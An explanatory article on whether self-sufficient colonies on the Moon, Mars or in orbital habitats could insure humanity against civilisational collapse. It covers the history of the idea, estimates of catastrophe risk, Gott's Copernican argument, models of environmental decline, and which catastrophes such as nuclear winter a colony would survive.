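# Whether colonies beyond Earth can reduce the risk of civilisational collapse, and how soon they would be needed

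## What is the argument for colonies as insurance against collapse?

Space colonisation is the founding of permanent human settlements beyond Earth. Its advocates have wanted it for minerals, solar power, living space and the relief of Earth's environment. One of their most common reasons is survival, since a self-sufficient colony could allow humanity to survive a catastrophe that ruined Earth. The argument often includes a deadline, because people have had weapons and industries capable of wrecking their civilisation since 1945. The window of peril is the period from then until a colony exists that no longer needs Earth.

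No such colony exists, or anything close to one. Crews have occupied the International Space Station, a laboratory in low orbit, continuously since November 2000, but they have always depended on supplies from Earth.

### Collapse and extinction

Civilisational collapse means the loss of industrial society over most of the world. Power grids and fertiliser plants stop working, long-distance trade ends, and a great many people die. Many others survive, and they may rebuild in a few generations, in a thousand years, or never. Extinction means the death of every human being. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so it includes a permanent collapse but not one that people reverse after three centuries, however terrible those centuries are.

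A colony does not stop either disaster from striking Earth, so any benefit would come afterwards. It could not take in Earth's population, but Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, an engineering study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, notes that a refuge does not need to have room for a mass evacuation.

The argument is simplest for extinction. If p is the chance that everyone on Earth dies within some period, and q is the chance that the colony survives if that happens, then a colony that is in working order for the whole period lowers the chance of human extinction by p × q. Turyshev uses illustrative values of 1% over a century for p and 0.9 for q, which would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.1%. The chance that everyone on Earth dies would still be 1%.

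Collapse is harder to put into a formula. If people survive on Earth, the species goes on with or without a colony, but a colony could help them recover by providing knowledge, working machines and people who know how to run them. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), a proposal for a data archive on the Moon, makes the archive's value for recovery depend on the settlers around it. They would have to be largely self-sufficient and would need spacecraft, energy and manufacturing to begin the work. A colony without a ship that could land on Earth could still radio instructions to anyone with a working receiver.

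Astronomers have made a more general case while studying how long other civilisations might last. A species on one planet with the same small chance of extinction every year will eventually die out. If that chance is one in a thousand, the species has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a self-sufficient colony on the Moon or Mars as a "lifeboat" whose people can resettle Earth after any disaster. The species then dies out only if both worlds fail before either can resettle the other. If each world faced a one-in-a-thousand risk per year, and the risks were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be one in a million.

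### Where a colony could go

The Moon is the nearest candidate. A radio signal reaches it in 1.3 seconds, and the Apollo crews took about three days. Distances to places beyond the Moon change as the planets move, so travel times vary too. The route from Earth to another planet that uses the least fuel is half of an ellipse that touches both orbits. It takes ½ × ((1 + r) ÷ 2)^1.5 years, where r is the destination's distance from the Sun divided by Earth's. For Mars, r is about 1.5, which gives eight and a half months. Ships that burn more fuel can go faster. The table uses the least-fuel route for everything beyond the Moon and treats all orbits as circles.

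| Place | Distance from Earth | One-way trip | Gravity (Earth = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 384,000 km | about 3 days | 0.17 |
| Rotating habitat on the Moon's orbit | 384,000 km | a few days | up to 1, set by the spin |
| Venus, floating in the clouds | 41–258 million km | about 5 months | 0.9 |
| Mars | 79–379 million km | about 8½ months | 0.38 |
| Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt | 265–565 million km | about 1.3 years | 0.03 |
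| Callisto, a moon of Jupiter | 630–930 million km | about 2.7 years | 0.13 |
| Titan, a moon of Saturn | 1.3–1.6 billion km | about 6.1 years | 0.14 |

Most advocates of a single destination choose Mars. Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, gives the usual reasons in *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, a 2017 paper based on a conference talk. He objects that the Moon is small, has no atmosphere, has fewer resources than Mars and has a day 28 Earth days long. Mars has a day of about 24 and a half hours, and its thin air is mostly carbon dioxide, which settlers could compress to grow plants. The drawback is that Earth and Mars line up for an economical flight only once every 26 months, so a settlement could not get spare parts quickly.

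The physicist Gerard O'Neill thought people should build colonies in free space rather than on planets. In *The Colonization of Space*, O'Neill (1974) proposed hollow cylinders made mostly from lunar material. Each cylinder rotates, pressing its inhabitants against the inside wall, which serves as the ground. His largest design is 32 kilometres long with a radius of 3.2 kilometres, and it turns once every 114 seconds to give inhabitants their normal weight. One favoured site is L5, a point on the Moon's orbit 60 degrees behind the Moon, where a habitat can hold its position. Asteroids could also supply material or serve as the shell. Michaud (1986), in *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a history of the American space movement, credits the writer Dandridge Cole with describing habitats inside hollowed-out asteroids by 1963.

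### What separates an outpost from a colony

O'Neill compared the space missions of his day to early Antarctic expeditions, which lived entirely on what they had brought from home. An outpost depends on supplies in this way, so even a large one that people have occupied for decades can be useless once Earth stops sending ships. A self-sufficient colony is a settlement beyond Earth that can keep its people healthy, raise new generations and replace its own equipment indefinitely without deliveries from Earth. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, by the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023), defines colonising space as creating self-sustaining colonies.

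For each thing a settlement cannot do without, Turyshev adds what the settlement makes to what it imports, then subtracts what it loses and what it commits to growth. After a collapse on Earth, imports are zero. If the settlement then makes less than it uses, it lives off its reserve, and the number of years it has left is the usable reserve divided by the yearly shortfall.

Suppose a Martian town makes 90% of the water filters it uses and keeps one year's supply in store. Without imports, it uses up a tenth of the store each year, so the store lasts ten years. If the town makes 95%, the store lasts twenty. Only a town that makes all of its filters can go on indefinitely, and the same is true of its medicines, pump seals, electronics and the machines that make them. The first essential item to run out sets the limit, so a town that grows all of its food could still fail because it ran out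 of valves.

Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of its air, water, food or equipment that a settlement renews from its own resources. A settlement can have high closure in air and water and still depend completely on Earth for computer chips. Such dependence is normal on Earth, where thousands of firms on several continents may contribute to one product. *Diversifying our planetary portfolio*, a 2007 essay in The Space Review, describes the main obstacle to a lasting settlement, ahead of rockets, as shrinking this worldwide industry into something a small population can run.

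The date that matters for insurance is the readiness date, when a colony becomes self-sufficient. This comes after the first landing and the arrival of the first permanent residents, perhaps by a very long time.

### How the argument developed

Early writers proposed space settlements to gain room and sunlight. In the first decades of the twentieth century, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, imagined greenhouses and homes for millions in orbit. The British scientist J. D. Bernal described inhabited spheres circling the Sun in 1929.

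In December 1969 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed space settlement as an answer to the threat of human extinction after a nuclear war. According to Scott's *Securing Adjustable Climate*, a history of the 1970s enthusiasm for space colonies, Dyson had little interest in Mars and preferred "isolated city states floating in the void", some perhaps attached to comets.

The insurance comparison was in print by May 1974, when the *New York Times* ran a front-page report on a small conference about space habitats that O'Neill had organised at Princeton. In that report, as Scott recounts, the Columbia physicist Gerald Feinberg said that colonies would be "insurance for the continuity of the human race" in a world threatened by nuclear devastation or catastrophic pollution.

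O'Neill argued for colonies mainly as a way to solve problems on Earth, rather than as insurance against collapse. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a book based on computer models from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that Earth could not support the growth rates of the time much beyond 2100. Michaud presents O'Neill's colonies as a way out of those limits, which fits the problems that O'Neill promised to solve: poverty, pollution, crowding, energy and the overheating of the planet. O'Neill hesitated to add war to the list, and when he did, he hoped that new land would give nations less to fight over. He thought that a first colony of 10,000 people could be ready by 1988.

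Louis Halle, a former US State Department official, argued in the summer 1980 issue of *Foreign Affairs* that colonies in space would protect humanity if there were a global nuclear war. Dyson had connected space with human survival eleven years earlier and Feinberg six years earlier, though some accounts treat Halle's article as the first to do so.

The best-known version of the argument comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote in *Pale blue dot* (Sagan, 1994) that self-sufficient communities on many worlds would leave the species "insulated from catastrophe". He wrote that, for the first time in Earth's 4.5-billion-year history, a species had become able to wipe itself out and to travel to other planets. He attributed both abilities to the same technology and placed their arrival within a few centuries of each other. On this view, it remains open which ability people will use first.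 Sagan wanted a permanent human presence in space partly to protect against catastrophes that nobody can foresee.

Other advocates cared as much about saving knowledge as about saving people. The journalist William Burrows and the biochemist Robert Shapiro founded the Alliance to Rescue Civilization, which called for a backup facility on the Moon. The facility would preserve the sciences and the arts, and its residents would resettle Earth after a worldwide war or disaster. The Lifeboat Foundation, another private group, absorbed the Alliance in 2007.

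In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking gave humanity a thousand years to establish colonies or die out, and in 2010 he gave it two hundred. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), an essay by an opponent of space colonies, reports that he later reduced the figure to one hundred. In 2007 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott calculated a deadline of 46 years from a statistical argument about how long human spaceflight is likely to continue.

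In his paper, Musk argues that people will either stay on Earth until some eventual extinction event or become a species living on several planets. He gives no date for the extinction event and says he has no immediate doomsday in mind. He insists that an outpost is different from a self-sustaining city, and puts the threshold for a city at a million people.

The insurance argument therefore has two versions. Musk's assumes only that something will go badly wrong on Earth given enough time, which almost nobody disputes. Halle and Sagan are concerned with a danger that already exists, so for them a colony that comes too late is no use. *Diversifying our planetary portfolio* makes much the same distinction. The Space Review's essayist calls species survival a strong argument for eventual colonies but a questionable one for the space projects likely in the near term.

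### The premises

The argument with a deadline is the more demanding one. Written out in full, it has six premises.

1. The danger is serious, and it began with industrial and nuclear power. Asteroids and supervolcanoes have threatened people for as long as there have been people, and the species' long survival suggests that neither is likely to end it in any given century. The hurry comes from newer dangers such as nuclear war, environmental ruin and engineered disease.

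2. A colony would survive what ruins Earth. This has to hold for each threat separately. An asteroid that hits Earth leaves Mars alone, but Turyshev names shared germs, shared software and war as ways in which one disaster could reach both places. A danger of that kind is a correlated risk.

3. People can make a colony self-sufficient. They would need enough founders, healthy children in a place with weak gravity and strong radiation, and an industry able to reproduce its own machines.

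4. The colony can be ready in time. Its readiness date has to come before the catastrophe does. A colony that is nine-tenths finished on that day is an outpost whose supplies have just stopped. Musk guessed at 40 to 100 years from the first ship's departure for Mars.

5. The colony adds less danger than it removes. New settlements could bring new rivalries and new weapons, and any increase in the chance of catastrophe counts against the protection they give.

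6. Nothing cheaper does the same job. The competitors include shelters, food reserves, asteroid deflection and the prevention of war. Turyshev makes the comparison by subtraction: if measures on Earth would avert half of the expected loss and a colony would avert nine-tenths, the colony's advantage is the remaining four-tenths, and its extra cost has to be worth that much, unless it brings other benefits.

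A person can accept only some of these claims and still want a colony. Someone who expects self-sufficiency to take five hundred years may want to start anyway, for the sake of whatever happens after that, but has no reason to count on a colony in a nuclear war this century.

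## How long might the window of peril last?

The window of peril closes when somebody finishes a self-sufficient colony, unless a catastrophe comes first. Nobody can put a date on the catastrophe, so researchers estimate a hazard rate instead: the chance per year that it happens, if it has not happened yet. If the rate stays at a constant value h, the chance of getting through t years is

S(t) = exp(−ht)

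If the annual risk, h, is 0.1% (0.001), the chance of getting through 100 years is about 90%. At 0.2% it is 82%, and at 1% it is 37%. The chance falls to 50% after 0.693 ÷ h years, which is 693 years at 0.1% and 69 years at 1%. An expert who puts h at 0.1% would therefore expect even odds in the 28th century, while one who puts it at 1% would expect them in the 2090s.

Real rates rise in a crisis and fall when rivals disarm, so the sum of the yearly rates replaces ht. The rate also depends heavily on which event it describes. The rate for nuclear war is higher than the rate for collapse through nuclear war, since industrial society might survive the war, and the rate for extinction through nuclear war is lower still.

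### Judgement and forecasts

The Nobel laureate physicist David Gross estimates the chance of nuclear war at about 2% a year, a number he calls crude. Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year* lists his reasons, including the decay of arms control, the war in Europe and the difficulty of keeping the peace among nine nuclear-armed states. Gross calculates that at this rate the chance of a nuclear war would reach 50% after about 35 years. The average wait would be 50 years.

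The historical record is only a weak check on estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war. There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945. The chance of that was about 20% if the risk was 2% a year, 44% if it was 1%, and 85% if it was 0.2%. The record makes a rate of 5% hard to believe, but it isn't enough to determine whether the rate is closer to 2% or 0.2%.

In a survey presented by Harvard's Belfer Center, the median nuclear expert gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median "superforecaster", someone with a proven record of accurate predictions about world affairs, gave about 1%. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives an annual risk of about 0.092%, based on the same research, which comes to 9% over a century. The Second World War killed several times 10 million people, and industrial society survived it. Estimates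 for a full-scale nuclear war are rarer. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), professional forecasters from the prediction site Metaculus gave a 0.35% chance that one would begin in 2022. They made the forecast in March, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, so it describes an unusually tense year.

Other estimates cover every cause at once. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Some later writers, including Simpson (2016) in *Apocalypse Now?*, have turned this estimate of collapse into even odds of extinction, which is a far stronger claim.

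In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapse, at one in six over the next hundred years. He put the risk from artificial intelligence at one in ten and from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. His estimates for nuclear war and climate change were about one in a thousand each, because he expects people to survive both and recover. His estimate for nuclear war is therefore compatible with the experts' 5% for a nuclear catastrophe.

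Simpson cites a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Their separate estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years were 20% and 9%. The two groups debated for months, but neither changed the other's views much.

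The newest survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), concerns events much smaller than civilisational collapse. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050.

The table converts the main estimates into constant yearly rates.

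| Estimate | Event | Rate per year | Chance of avoiding it for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Nuclear war | 2% | 14% |
| Belfer Center survey, experts | Nuclear catastrophe killing 10 million or more | 0.24% | 78% |
| Belfer Center survey, superforecasters | The same | 0.05% | 95% |
| Rees | End of present civilisation | 0.7% | 49% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Death of over a tenth of humanity | 0.29% | 75% |
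| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | 0.12% | 89% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 0.18% | 83% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Extinction | 0.08% | 92% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 0.01% | 99% |

All of these estimates are opinions. The superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting events at most a year or two ahead, and nobody has a track record of predicting the end of civilisation.

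### Gott's Copernican argument

J. Richard Gott tried to predict how long things will last without relying on opinion. The physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a critique from 2000, that Gott thought of his method while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969. Gott had no reason to think he had come at a special moment in the Wall's life, so he assumed even odds that his visit fell in the middle half of it. Since the Wall was eight years old, this gave even odds that it would last between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

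The general rule takes two steps. If your moment is not special, you are equally likely to be at any point in the thing's total life, so the chance that you are in the first fraction X of it is X. Someone at exactly that point has (1 ÷ X − 1) times as much future ahead as past behind. Rearranged, this gives

P(future is at least Y times the past) = 1 ÷ (1 + Y)

With Y = 1, anything you come across has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it has lasted so far. With 95% confidence, its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past.

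In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) applied the rule to crewed spaceflight, which began in 1961. Spaceflight was then 46 years old, so it had even odds of ending within another 46 years, and this gave him his 2053 deadline for a Mars colony. The same calculation gave 2025 in 1993, when Gott first published the rule. In 2026, when spaceflight is 65 years old, it gives 2091, with a 95% range of 20 months to about 2,500 years for the time spaceflight has left.

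So the deadline has moved 66 years in 33 years, but the rule is still consistent with itself. In 1993 it gave spaceflight a 32 ÷ 65 chance, about 49%, of lasting until 2026. Multiplying that by today's even odds of reaching 2091 gives 25%, the same chance the rule gave in 1993 of reaching 2091. The implied hazard rate is one divided by the age, so it has fallen from 3.1% a year in 1993 to 1.5% now. Under the rule, anything that survives looks safer as it ages. But the rule cannot supply a fixed date to plan for, since every year without a cancellation pushes the date back two years.

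The deadline also concerns the end of spaceflight, which could come without a collapse. A few governments could end it by cutting funding, even in prosperous times. Gott's rule gives the human species, which is about 200,000 years old, between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, but he worries that people will lose the means of leaving Earth long before they need it.

Caves (2008), in a sequel to the earlier critique, accepts the rule for a thing whose age you do not know. For example, half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives. Once you learn a dog's age, though, your forecast should depend on what you know about how long dogs live, and the Copernican principle adds nothing. That forecast matches Gott's only if you assume beforehand that the probability of a total lifetime T falls off as 1/T², which is reasonable only when you can identify no natural time scale for the thing.

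In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and all six dogs were dead by 2008. Gott replies that a sample of the oldest dogs is special by definition, and he points to fairer tests, such as one in which 295 of the 312 world leaders in power on one day in 1993 left office within his 95% range. But he picked those leaders without regard to how long they had served, and Caves agrees that the rule works in that case.

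Crewed spaceflight is a single thing of known age, but we also know that several governments and private companies fly crews, and their budgets and plans are public. These facts are better evidence about the next twenty years than its age of 65 years. In the comments on an article about Gott at Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar travel, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that anyone reasoning this way in 1960 would have predicted the end of the space programme before the 1970s. Anyone who used the rule before late 1962 has turned out wrong, even on the 95% range. Gott can answer that the rule must always fail for a few early observers, but observers can't tell at the time whether they are among them.

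Simpson uses a version of the doomsday argument that counts births instead of years. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If your place in that sequence is not special, the chance that fewer than B births are still to come is B ÷ (B + 100 billion). At 140 million births a year, about 12 billion people would be born from 2016 to 2100, which makes the chance of extinction by 2100 roughly one in ten. Simpson lets the number of past births be three times higher or lower and arrives at 13%, or about 0.2% a year. The usual rebuttal is that you are more likely to exist in a universe with many people, which favours long futures and cancels the argument. Simpson answers that a universe with many small civilisations can also contain many people.

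He also warns against starting the count from a recent landmark, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. Only a small share of all humans have been born since 1945, but picking that date because it is recent guarantees a short forecast. So it would be a mistake to apply Gott's rule to the window of peril, now 81 years old, and conclude that it has even odds of ending by 2107. Gott's choice of 1961 is open to some of the same suspicion.

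### Models of environmental decline

A third approach is to simulate the damage. The best-known attempt to set environmental collapse against progress into space comes from Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, who put the chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse below 10%. Their model has two parts. The first links the number of people, N, to the area of forest, R:

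dN/dt = rN(1 − N ÷ βR)

dR/dt = r′R(1 − R ÷ R_c) − a₀NR

In Bologna and Aquino's model, the population grows at up to 1% a year until it reaches the number that the forest can support. The forest regrows at up to 0.1% a year towards its original 60 million square kilometres, while each person clears a fixed share of what remains. The population therefore rises to a peak, which they call the "no-return point", and then declines as the forest shrinks. The timing of the peak depends mostly on how many people each square kilometre of forest can support. At 170 people, which they consider most realistic, the peak comes 22 years after the simulation starts in 2000. At 700, it comes after 130 years.

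The second part is technology, which Bologna and Aquino measure by energy use. It grows in random bursts with pauses between them. During a burst it doubles every two years, a pace they take from Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips. Civilisation succeeds if its energy use, now about 10¹³ watts, reaches the entire output of the Sun, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, before the population peaks. Getting there takes 180 years on average, longer than the time before either peak. They ran 10,000 random histories for each setting. Fewer than 10% succeeded with β at 700, and none did with β at 170 unless technology grew more than four times as fast.

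Bologna and Aquino define success too narrowly, because they assume that a civilisation must capture all the Sun's power before it can spread through the solar system. A self-sufficient town on Mars would need far less, so their 10% is not the chance of founding a colony in time. Their growth rate, however, is too optimistic. World energy use has lately grown by about 2% a year, and at that pace it would take nearly 1,600 years to match the Sun's output.

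Even the collapse is partly an assumption. A resource economist's critique, Mereconomics' *Oh, wait, did I forget the word “eventually” there?* (2022), points out that the equations produce a gradual decline after the peak, but Bologna and Aquino expect the real one to be chaotic. The critique also reruns the model, changing only each person's share of forest clearance, which now falls slightly every year through policy or better technology. A fall of 1% a year is enough to prevent any overshoot when β is 700, but 5% is needed when β is 170.

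Forest clearance has slowed. Bologna and Aquino took their rate from satellite data for 2000 to 2012, which showed about 19 million hectares of forest lost each year. UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* gives a net loss of 10.7 million hectares a year in the 1990s and 4.12 million from 2015 to 2025. Net loss counts regrowth, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the recent one is only a thousandth of the world's forest per year. The supposedly realistic case has also made a wrong prediction already. With β at 170, the equations predict that world population would peak at just over 6 billion around 2022, but the real population passed 8 billion that year and is still growing.

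In *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability*, Aquino and Bologna (2021) themselves changed one input, letting population growth slow as it has since the 1960s. The chance of success stayed very low with β below 600, but at 700 the change raised it from between 10% and 20% to over 90%. The result changes too much with one realistic correction to be a basis for a deadline.

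Forecasts of this sort have a poor record. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner extended the population trend of his time and found that the population would reach infinity in 2026. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) redid his calculations with newer data in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. The projected population no longer reached infinity, because birth rates had fallen.

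Even clean power does not remove the limit on energy, because almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Today that heat is trivial beside sunlight, but at around 10¹⁶ watts, some 500 times present use, it would begin to warm the planet noticeably. Von Hoerner assumed growth of 7% a year and expected trouble by 2050. At the historical 2% to 2.6%, Mullan and Haqq-Misra find that waste heat starts to matter between 2260 and 2330. Warming of 12°C, which they take as the most that people could physically endure, follows between 2290 and 2370, or a few decades later if all the energy is solar. Greenhouse gases could do comparable damage by about 2300 if the worst projections hold. Growth has to change by around these dates, but the change need not cause a collapse. Energy use could level off at a few times today's amount and never reach the heat limit.

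### Hoyle's one-chance argument

If civilisation collapses before colonies are founded, the survivors' descendants could still found them if they managed to rebuild an industrial society. The British astronomer Fred Hoyle thought they could not. In *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964) he called the climb to high technology "a one-shot affair". The first industrial societies began with coal near the surface, shallow oil and rich ores. Much of that has since been extracted, and people who had lost modern machines could not reach the rest, because it takes machines that the easy deposits made possible.

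How much of the risk of collapse counts as existential depends on how often collapse is permanent. At Rees's rate of 0.7% a year, the existential risk is 0.07% a year if one collapse in ten is permanent. If Hoyle is right that every deep collapse is permanent, it is the full 0.7%, and a colony is worth far more.

His argument is weakest on metals. Mining moves metal from the ground into cities, where it is easier to find and much purer. Copper ore today often contains less than 1% copper, while an old cable is almost all copper. Remelting aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make it from ore. Steel rusts, but rust is iron oxide, as are the main iron ores. A smaller population would have an enormous stock of scrap per person, for centuries at least. After tens of thousands of years of burial and erosion, the prospects for recovering the metal would be worse.

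Fuel is the harder problem. Much of the easily extracted oil has gone. Coal is more plentiful, with proven reserves of about a trillion tonnes, whereas Britain mined only about 30 billion tonnes in its entire industrial history. Much of the remaining coal is too deep to mine with simple pumps, though some thick seams, such as those in Wyoming, are close enough to the surface for open pits. Hoyle's argument gets stronger the longer the present civilisation keeps burning coal, because mining leaves less of this accessible coal each decade.

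Survivors would have other sources of energy. Water wheels drove the early cotton mills, and a simple generator needs little more than magnets, copper wire and something to turn it. Charcoal can replace coal in making iron, as it still does in parts of Brazil, although producing it takes a lot of woodland. Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who has written a guide to rebuilding civilisation, judged in 2015 that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult but did not rule it out. Unlike the first industrialists, survivors would also know that electric motors and vaccines are possible, and would probably have some books on how to make them.

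No society has ever industrialised without fossil fuels, so none of this is proof, but it suggests that a second attempt would be slow rather than hopeless. The first took about 250 years from the earliest practical steam engine to the first crewed spaceflight. A society with large hydroelectric dams could make rocket propellant without oil, by using electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. But a society able to build those rockets could probably also build nuclear weapons, which would open a new window of peril.

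## Which catastrophes would a colony survive?

Suppose humanity has two settlements, each with a 10% chance of loss over the next century. If the risks are independent, so that the loss of one does not change the odds for the other, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the risks are fully correlated, anything that destroys one settlement destroys the other, so the chance of losing both is 10% and the second settlement adds no protection.

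Most real cases fall in between, because settlements have some dangers in common and others of their own. If c is the chance of a disaster that strikes everywhere, and a is the chance that a settlement otherwise dies of a local cause, the chance of losing all of n settlements is

P = c + (1 − c) × aⁿ

If the shared risk c is 1% and each settlement's separate risk a is 9.1%, each settlement still has the same 10% risk as before, but the chance of losing both is 1.8%. With ten settlements, the chance of losing all of them is 1.0%, and a thousand would do no better, because the 1% shared risk remains however many there are.

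In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord thinks that disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat more likely to strike other planets if they strike one (quoted in Rendall, 2024, *Space settlement and the time of perils*). He calls a few risks "almost completely correlated". His examples are AI with goals opposed to ours and vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the physics of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

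A colony's chance of surviving a catastrophe that has struck Earth has to be worked out separately for each threat. In *Security Among The Stars*, an essay for the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, Christopher Lankhof (2022) goes through the widely accepted existential risks one by one and concludes that settlement would immediately reduce some, such as supervolcanoes, and leave others unchanged, such as rogue AI.

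Lankhof also points out that a colony's own design can make its risks correlated with Earth's. If an outpost still needs supplies from Earth, any disaster that ends industrial society there will end the outpost too. Lankhof sees a trade-off between a settlement's profits and its security. A town that buys its pumps from Earth and sells research in return can cover its costs, but it depends on Earth for both the pumps and the customers. The rest of this section assumes a self-sufficient colony.

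### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

A colony does best against asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres across. It darkened the sky over the whole Earth, but it would have had little effect on a town on Mars. The same is true of the ash and sulphur from a giant eruption. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, classes both as threats that ruin one planet's atmosphere without affecting other planets.

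Asteroid and comet impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are also among the catastrophes least likely to make a colony necessary this century. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a million for asteroids and comets, and about one in 10,000 for supervolcanoes. Astronomers have found nearly all the asteroids of dinosaur-killing size that come near Earth, and none of those is due to hit it in that time. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to guard against, because astronomers might spot one only months before it hit.

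It is also unclear whether either would kill everyone. The Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, was one of the largest of the past two million years. People with stone tools survived it, and at one site on the South African coast they seem to have done well.

A few natural dangers could harm every settlement in the solar system. Stone lists superflares from the Sun and nearby exploding stars. Mars has no thick atmosphere to absorb their radiation, so its people would depend on rock or soil overhead for shielding.

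### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

A colony far from Earth should survive the direct effects of a nuclear war, unless the combatants carry the war into space. Intercontinental missiles reach about 7 kilometres a second, but a spacecraft needs about 11 to leave Earth, so existing missiles can't hit Mars. The fallout and smoke would also stay behind. A habitat in low orbit would be much less safe. In 1962 a US nuclear test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, left radiation in orbit that disabled several satellites. Launch sites would be likely targets too, so even a distant colony could lose its link to Earth on the first day.

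The war would be much less likely to kill everyone on Earth. Hunger would probably cause most of the deaths. Burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out, and it would block sunlight for years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published the main study of the effect on food in *Nature Food* in 2022. They used a climate model to estimate how six possible amounts of soot would change temperature, rain and sunlight, then modelled crops and fisheries under those conditions.

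The last column of the table gives the number of people who would have no food at the end of the second year if all international food trade had stopped and everyone else got just enough to live on.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
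| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five cases are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war of the United States and its allies against Russia. The world's crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after that last war. The study used the 2010 population of 6.7 billion, and about a billion people survive even in its worst case. Australia and New Zealand fare best because their wheat and grazing suffer less, though Xia and colleagues expect refugees to try to get there.

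The amount of soot is the least certain part of the famine estimate. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires from a 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot stayed too low to last, so it had little effect on the world's climate. Robock's group replied that the simulated city held too little flammable material. If Reisner is right, the famine would be far smaller. But the food models leave out the loss of fertiliser, fuel and spare parts, which could make the famine worse.

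In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman asked Luke Oman, one of the climate scientists behind the earlier work on 150 million tonnes of soot, how likely that much soot was to kill everyone. Oman put the probability between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. He expected people in the Southern Hemisphere to survive, especially on islands, where the sea keeps temperatures steadier. This is one expert's judgement, but the reasons for it are good, because extinction would require every group to die out, including those with fishing boats and a mild coast.

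The next risk is that the survivors die out later. In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez studied collapses that kill half or even 90% of humanity and thought extinction very unlikely to follow from either. She reasoned that the survivors would live in many scattered groups, and that stored food and abandoned goods would give them time to relearn farming.

With Oman's higher figure, a colony could lower the chance of human extinction by at most 0.01 percentage points, even if the largest modelled war were certain to happen. Its value after a nuclear war would depend almost entirely on whether it helped a billion survivors to rebuild when they would otherwise have failed.

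### A ruined Earth and an untouched Mars

Even in its best conditions, Mars is a worse place to live than Earth would be after any of these disasters. The table's figures for a ruined Earth come from a climate simulation of 150 million tonnes of soot that Robock, Oman and Stenchikov published in 2007.

| | Earth today | Earth after 150 million tonnes of soot | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure | 1,013 millibars | the same | about 6 millibars |
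| Oxygen in the air | 21% | 21% | under 0.2% |
| Water | oceans, rivers, rain | the same, with about 45% less rain and snow | ice and a trace of vapour |
| Average temperature | 15°C | about 7°C in the worst years | about −60°C |
| Radiation | 2.4 millisieverts a year | deadly under heavy fallout at first, then falling fast | about 245 millisieverts a year outdoors |

Air pressure on Mars is so low that a person without a suit would pass out in seconds. Water boils there near its freezing point, so settlers would have to dig up ice and melt it under pressure. The rover Curiosity measured about 0.67 millisieverts of radiation a day on the surface, roughly a hundred times the natural dose on Earth.

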